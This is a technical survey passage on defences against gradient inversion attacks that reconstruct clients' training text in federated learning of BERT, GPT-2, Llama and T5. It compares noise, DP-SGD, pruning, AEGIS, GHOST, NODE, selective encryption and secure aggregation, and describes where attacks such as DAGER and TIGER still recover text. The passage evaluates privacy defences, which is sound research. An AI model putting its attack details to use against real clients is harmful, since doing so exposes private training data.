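T5 differs from BERT in how it encodes word order as well as in having cross-attention. BART also has cross-attention, but it adds position vectors as BERT does. Running the same attack on T5 and BART, with equal batch sizes and a real target text, would show how much of T5's apparent resistance comes from how it encodes word order.

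## Do defences protect some architectures better than others?

Added noise has shown the clearest difference between architectures so far. A small amount removed about half of the text that TIGER recovered from an encoder, but hardly affected its attack on a decoder when each batch held one passage. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attention mask. With a different attack and defence, GPT-2 was easier to protect than BERT. Neither the TIGER tests nor the defence papers of 2026 include an encoder-decoder language model, so conclusions about T5 and BART can only be inferred from the equations.

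### Noise

The client can add a random number, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every entry of its gradient before sending it. This noise damages the span check because it has components in every direction. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the third column of the gradient was $(0,0,0)$. Noise fills it with small random numbers, so the columns span the whole space and every candidate token passes.

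An attacker can try to remove the noise by keeping only the strongest directions, meaning those with the largest singular values. A $d \times d$ matrix of pure noise has singular values up to about $2\sigma\sqrt d$, or $55\sigma$ for GPT-2 base, so any client direction much weaker than that can't be distinguished from the noise. DAGER's fixed cut-offs allow only for rounding error, whereas TIGER keeps as many directions as the batch has tokens and has no cut-off that could exclude a token.

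Kalikman and colleagues measured how much noise a client could add without losing much accuracy. They fine-tuned the Gemma 3 decoder on FictionalQA, a question-answering dataset, and tested it on four-option multiple-choice questions. Accuracy hardly changed until $\sigma$ exceeded 0.01, and it fell to random guessing by $\sigma = 1$. They then ran the attacks with $\sigma$ up to 0.001. The table gives TIGER's ROUGE-1 on 16-token passages.

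| Passages per batch | Decoder, no noise | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | Encoder, no noise | 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 71.1 | 90.8 | 48.1 |
| 2 | 98.9 | 89.8 | 49.6 | 38.1 | 87.8 | 27.9 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 92.9 | 42.2 | 27.8 | 80.9 | 20.4 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 27.8 | 19.4 | 71.0 | 21.3 |

On the decoder, DAGER's score for one passage fell from 93.7 to 0 at the lowest noise level, and it stayed at 0 for all larger batches and higher noise levels. Kalikman and colleagues kept DAGER's first cut-off at 0.00001 throughout, so a search attack with cut-offs tuned for noise might do better.

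Noise reduces text recovery more for larger batches, probably because the loss averages over the passages, so each one contributes less to the gradient while the noise stays the same. The first tokens of larger batches are also harder for an attacker to find. At $\sigma = 0.00005$, TIGER scored 91.2 on one 128-token passage but 39.7 on eight 16-token passages. Noise therefore protects a client with many short messages more than one with a single long document.

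On the encoder, TIGER's scores with four or more passages were close to LAMP's, which ranged from 16 to 23. Noise barely changed LAMP's scores, so an attack may score around 20 by chance from common words.

Kalikman and colleagues suggest that optimising all the embeddings jointly gives a weaker signal than recovering one token at a time. That can't explain the whole gap, because their joint attack on the decoder still scored 30.8 on four passages with five times the noise that reduced the encoder score to 20.4.

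The same $\sigma$ may also disturb the two models differently, because their sizes and training tasks differ. If the encoder's gradients are smaller, the same noise hides more of them. The accuracy test covered only the decoder, so it is unclear how much noise the encoder can tolerate before its accuracy drops. A fairer comparison would set the noise in proportion to each model's gradients.

### What DP-SGD adds

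Noise on each gradient entry is not by itself a privacy guarantee. Differential privacy, the standard formal guarantee, limits how much one training example can change the distribution of what the client sends. If $M$ is the client's randomised procedure, and $D$ and $D'$ are any two datasets that differ in one example, it requires

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

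for every set $S$ of possible outputs. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, the server can hardly tell whether a particular sentence was in the batch, whichever attack it uses.

An unusual sentence can have a very large gradient, and no fixed amount of noise hides a contribution of unlimited size. DP-SGD therefore clips first. It shrinks the gradient $g_i$ of each example to length $C$ if it is longer, and then adds noise in proportion to $C$:

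$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i\rVert / C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2C^2 I)\right)$$

The client also has to keep track of $\varepsilon$ over the whole of training, because the guarantee weakens with every round.

Kalikman and colleagues describe their results as reconstructions in "DP-defended" settings, but they add noise without clipping, so their noise levels don't correspond to any $\varepsilon$. If every passage's gradient had a norm of at most 1, noise of 0.001 would give an $\varepsilon$ of about 500,000 for one passage in one round, while useful guarantees usually have an $\varepsilon$ below about 10. TIGER's success at that noise level is weak evidence of how it would perform against clients that use DP-SGD at a meaningful strength.

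Strong noise can make a model much less accurate. In *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation*, clipping followed by noise of 0.05 reduced accuracy on SST-2 from 92% to 56% for one version of BERT base, but only from 91% to 88% for one version of BERT large. The paper has no matching results for decoders, because DAGER's code failed when the experimenters added noise.

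### Lower precision and pruning

Clients often train in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Rounding to this format moves real tokens slightly out of the span. With four passages per batch and no added noise, rounding lowered TIGER's ROUGE-1 from 99.1 to 94.5 on the decoder and from 72.2 to 65.5 on the encoder. DAGER's score dropped to zero on the decoder.

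DAGER may still work despite rounding in other setups. *AEGIS* (2026), which introduces a defence of the same name, reports ROUGE-1 scores of 97 to 99 for DAGER on Llama 2 7B with BF16 weights. However, the version of DAGER it describes also uses the embedding table's gradient, which the original doesn't need. Row sizes in that table survive rounding easily, which may explain the difference.

Pruning sets most gradient entries to zero. A gradient-matching attacker can limit the comparison to the entries that remain, so the attack may still work. A span check should be affected more, because zeroing entries moves each column away from the client's token vectors. The published results don't fit this well. In the token obfuscation paper, removing 99% of the entries at random left DAGER's scores on GPT-2 and three Llama models almost identical, at 86 or higher. That is hard to explain unless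 the pruning missed the matrices that DAGER uses. In *AEGIS*, DAGER scored between 55 and 81 on GPT-2 after the client removed the smaller half of the entries, and above 39 after it removed 99%.

### Frozen attention layers: AEGIS

Gupta and colleagues proposed freezing the embedding table as a defence against FILM, but this doesn't stop DAGER or TIGER. AEGIS protects both the embedding gradient and the attention gradients. The client freezes every attention weight, so those gradients are zero, and covers the embedding gradient with noise. If $g_v$ is the gradient row for token $v$ and $\bar m$ the average length of the non-zero rows, the client sends

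$$\tilde g_v = 0.3\,g_v + n_v, \qquad n_v \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \bar m^2 I)$$

Rows for absent words contain only noise. In GPT-2 base, the noise makes each row about 28 times as long as an average real row, so row length no longer shows which words occur. AEGIS also adds noise to the feed-forward gradients, because their columns span token vectors too.

The next table shows why a client needs more than one of these steps. It gives ROUGE-1 scores on GPT-2 for DAGER and for an attack that only compares the sizes of the embedding rows.

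| Defence | DAGER | Row sizes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 52.0 |
| Frozen attention | 50.9 | 50.9 |
| Noise on the embedding gradient | 100 | 2.4 |
| Both | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Both, plus feed-forward noise | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Feed-forward noise alone lowered DAGER's score to 54.6, which is odd because it leaves the attention gradients intact.

The tests cover nine decoders, from GPT-2 to the 13-billion-weight Llama 2, and two versions of BERT. DAGER usually scored above 95 on the undefended decoders and between 2 and 9 with AEGIS. The paper's text gives an upper limit of 0.5 for the defended scores, which contradicts its table. For BERT, the paper reports at least 87 without a defence and at most 0.6 with one. The undefended figure is surprisingly high, because *DAGER* reports much lower scores for BERT at the same batch size of eight.

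With the defence, perplexity (lower is better) fell from 26.0 to 25.6 on GPT-2 and from 25.7 to 22.1 on the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2, but rose by about 8% on the 13-billion-weight Llama 2.

AEGIS only partly stopped GRAB, a gradient-matching attack that doesn't depend on any particular matrix. On GPT-2, GRAB's ROUGE-1 fell from 66.0 to 28.3 on Rotten Tomatoes and from 53.3 to 46.3 on Wikipedia text, but rose from 38.8 to 52.6 on dialogues. Each score is an average over only three to five sentences.

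An attacker who knows the attention weights are frozen can run the span check on the feed-forward gradients instead. Against the full defence, this scored 26.5 on GPT-2 (36.2 with no defence) and 3.6 on the largest GPT-2. A stricter setting, which replaces the feed-forward gradients entirely with noise, reduced the score to 2 or 3 on both models. But the client's optimiser uses the same altered gradients, so those weights would learn nothing from the text. It isn't clear which setting the main perplexity figures used. The adaptive tests covered neither BERT nor an attacker who averages the noise over many rounds. Applying AEGIS to T5 would also mean freezing cross-attention, since its value gradients contain the encoder's output vectors.

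### Different words: GHOST

GHOST, the token obfuscation defence, changes the text instead of the gradient. Before training, the client replaces every token with one that has a similar embedding but a different meaning. An attack can then reconstruct the training text perfectly but recover only the substitute tokens, not the original ones.

For each token, GHOST lists the 70 nearest neighbours in the embedding table. It discards other forms of the same word and likely synonyms, such as tokens whose own 70 nearest neighbours include the original. It then chooses replacements from the rest that keep the model's internal vectors close to those of the original sentence. In one example, "The compromise apparently ends six months of stalled negotiations" becomes "Becauseromising bizarre concluded THREE kilometers had discouraged tensions".

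The experiments measured GHOST's drawbacks on 21 encoders and decoders, including BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, Llama and Gemma. The attacks tested were DLG, TAG, LAMP and GRAB on BERT, and DAGER on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, always with one sentence per batch. Every attack scored between 1 and 8 on ROUGE-1 against GHOST. On GPT-2 with Enron emails, for instance, GHOST reduced DAGER's score from 100 to 4.

The cost was often high. The first three rows below give accuracy, and the last three give perplexity.

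| Model and data | Original text | GHOST |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base, SST-2 | 92% | 82% |
| BERT large, ten question topics | 66% | 47% |
| DeBERTa large, SST-2 | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-2, Enron emails | 11.1 | 19.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, Enron emails | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Llama 2 13B, news | 3.3 | 58.7 |

The losses vary as much within architectures as between them. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* calls the degradation in generative models minor, which doesn't fit the last row.

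GHOST was tested against a stronger adaptive attacker than AEGIS was, one who has already recovered the altered text exactly and knows how the client altered it. The attacker tried five ways of guessing the original words, including a Llama model trained to translate altered text back, and the best ROUGE-1 score was 29. An attacker might do better by guessing a whole sentence, running GHOST on it and comparing the result with the recovered text, but none of the five methods did this.

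### Noise at right angles to the gradient

Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, treat DP-SGD, pruning and similar defences as functions that turn the true gradient $g$ into the gradient $g'$ that the client sends. They ask whether training still reaches nearly the same loss and whether $g'$ is far enough from $g$. If the gradient changes by at most $l_g$ per unit change in the input, then any input that reproduces $g'$ exactly lies at least $\lVert g' - g\rVert / l_g$ from the client's real input.

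Fixed noise becomes a problem late in training, when gradients are small and the noise dominates them. Ren and Zhang's defence, NODE, scales the noise with the gradient and keeps it at right angles to it:

$$g' = g + n, \qquad n \cdot g = 0, \qquad \lVert n\rVert = \tan\theta\,\lVert g\rVert$$

They recommend a cosine of 0.1 between $g$ and $g'$, which makes the noise about ten times as long as the gradient. This lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 89.3% on both small photographs and chest X-rays. On the photographs, the structural similarity of reconstructions by CI-Net, the strongest attack when no defence was used, fell from 0.99 to 0.08.

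All of these results come from existing attacks that weren't adapted to NODE, tested on ResNet-18, a convolutional image model. The method therefore has no results on any of the three language model architectures.

On a language model, the same angle would protect each matrix less as the model grows. The noise spreads over all $m$ weights, so the noise's singular values in one query gradient reach about $20\,\lVert g\rVert\sqrt{d/m}$. This is 5% of the whole gradient's length for BERT base and 1.5% for the seven-billion-weight Llama 2, so weaker directions from the client's data could remain visible above the noise.

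Ren and Zhang also claim that NODE has the same differential privacy budget as DP-SGD, under an assumption about gradient sizes. This can't be true under the standard definition. The client always sends a gradient exactly $1/\cos\theta$ times as long as the true one, so the server can calculate the true length. Two batches whose gradients differ in length would never produce the same output.

### Selective encryption

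Homomorphic encryption lets a server add up encrypted updates without reading them, but it can multiply the amount of communication and computing by 10 to 100. Gu, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested encrypting only part of a client's gradient in *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*. Their attacker knows the labels, attacks one sentence at a time and ignores the encrypted entries.

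Encrypting the gradient entries with the largest values worked best against LAMP. To hold LAMP's ROUGE-1 to 20 on CoLA, a client had to encrypt 40% of BERT's gradient but only 10% of GPT-2's. The decoder was therefore easier to protect, the opposite of the result with noise. This may be because LAMP generally does worse on GPT-2 even without a defence. The samples were also very small, with five sentences per dataset for LAMP.

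DAGER was much easier to stop. On GPT-2, encrypting either the largest 1% of gradient entries or the 0.2% that belong to the largest weights was enough. Encrypting all of GPT-2's attention gradients stopped DAGER completely, but LAMP still scored 70.9. Gu and colleagues did not run DAGER on BERT.

The choice of which gradient entries to encrypt could itself leak words. In a classifier, only words in the text have non-zero rows in the embedding gradient. If the client encrypts the largest entries, the positions of any encrypted entries in the embedding gradient reveal words from the text. The attacker in these tests did not use this information.

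### Secure aggregation

With secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of the clients' updates, because each client adds random masks that cancel out when summed. The span check then works only if the clients have fewer than $d$ tokens in total. Kalikman and colleagues note that TIGER's signal also fades as the total approaches $d$, but they did not test secure aggregation. With LoRA, the limit is about the rank $r$, which a few short sentences can exceed.

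DAGER's search would fail much sooner on an encoder than on a decoder. Suppose four clients each train on two sentences of twelve tokens, and their updates are summed. The total is 96 tokens, an eighth of the width of GPT-2 or BERT base. On GPT-2, the left-to-right search would handle the sum easily. On BERT, one client's update would give at most $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ candidate sentences, but the sum would give up to $8^{12}$, or about 69 billion, far more than DAGER can test. TIGER doesn't enumerate sentences, so it might still recover many of the words from the sum.

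The protection also depends on who else takes part. With only two clients, each can subtract its own update from the sum and see the other's exactly.

In an encoder-decoder model, the source and target texts would reach the limit separately, because the encoder and decoder have their own attention weights. Suppose eight clients each train T5 base on one 512-token document and its 60-token summary. The documents total 4,096 tokens, more than five times the model's width of 768, so the span check would reveal nothing about them. The summaries total only 480 tokens, so an attacker could still recover them if the untested prefix test in the first decoder block works.
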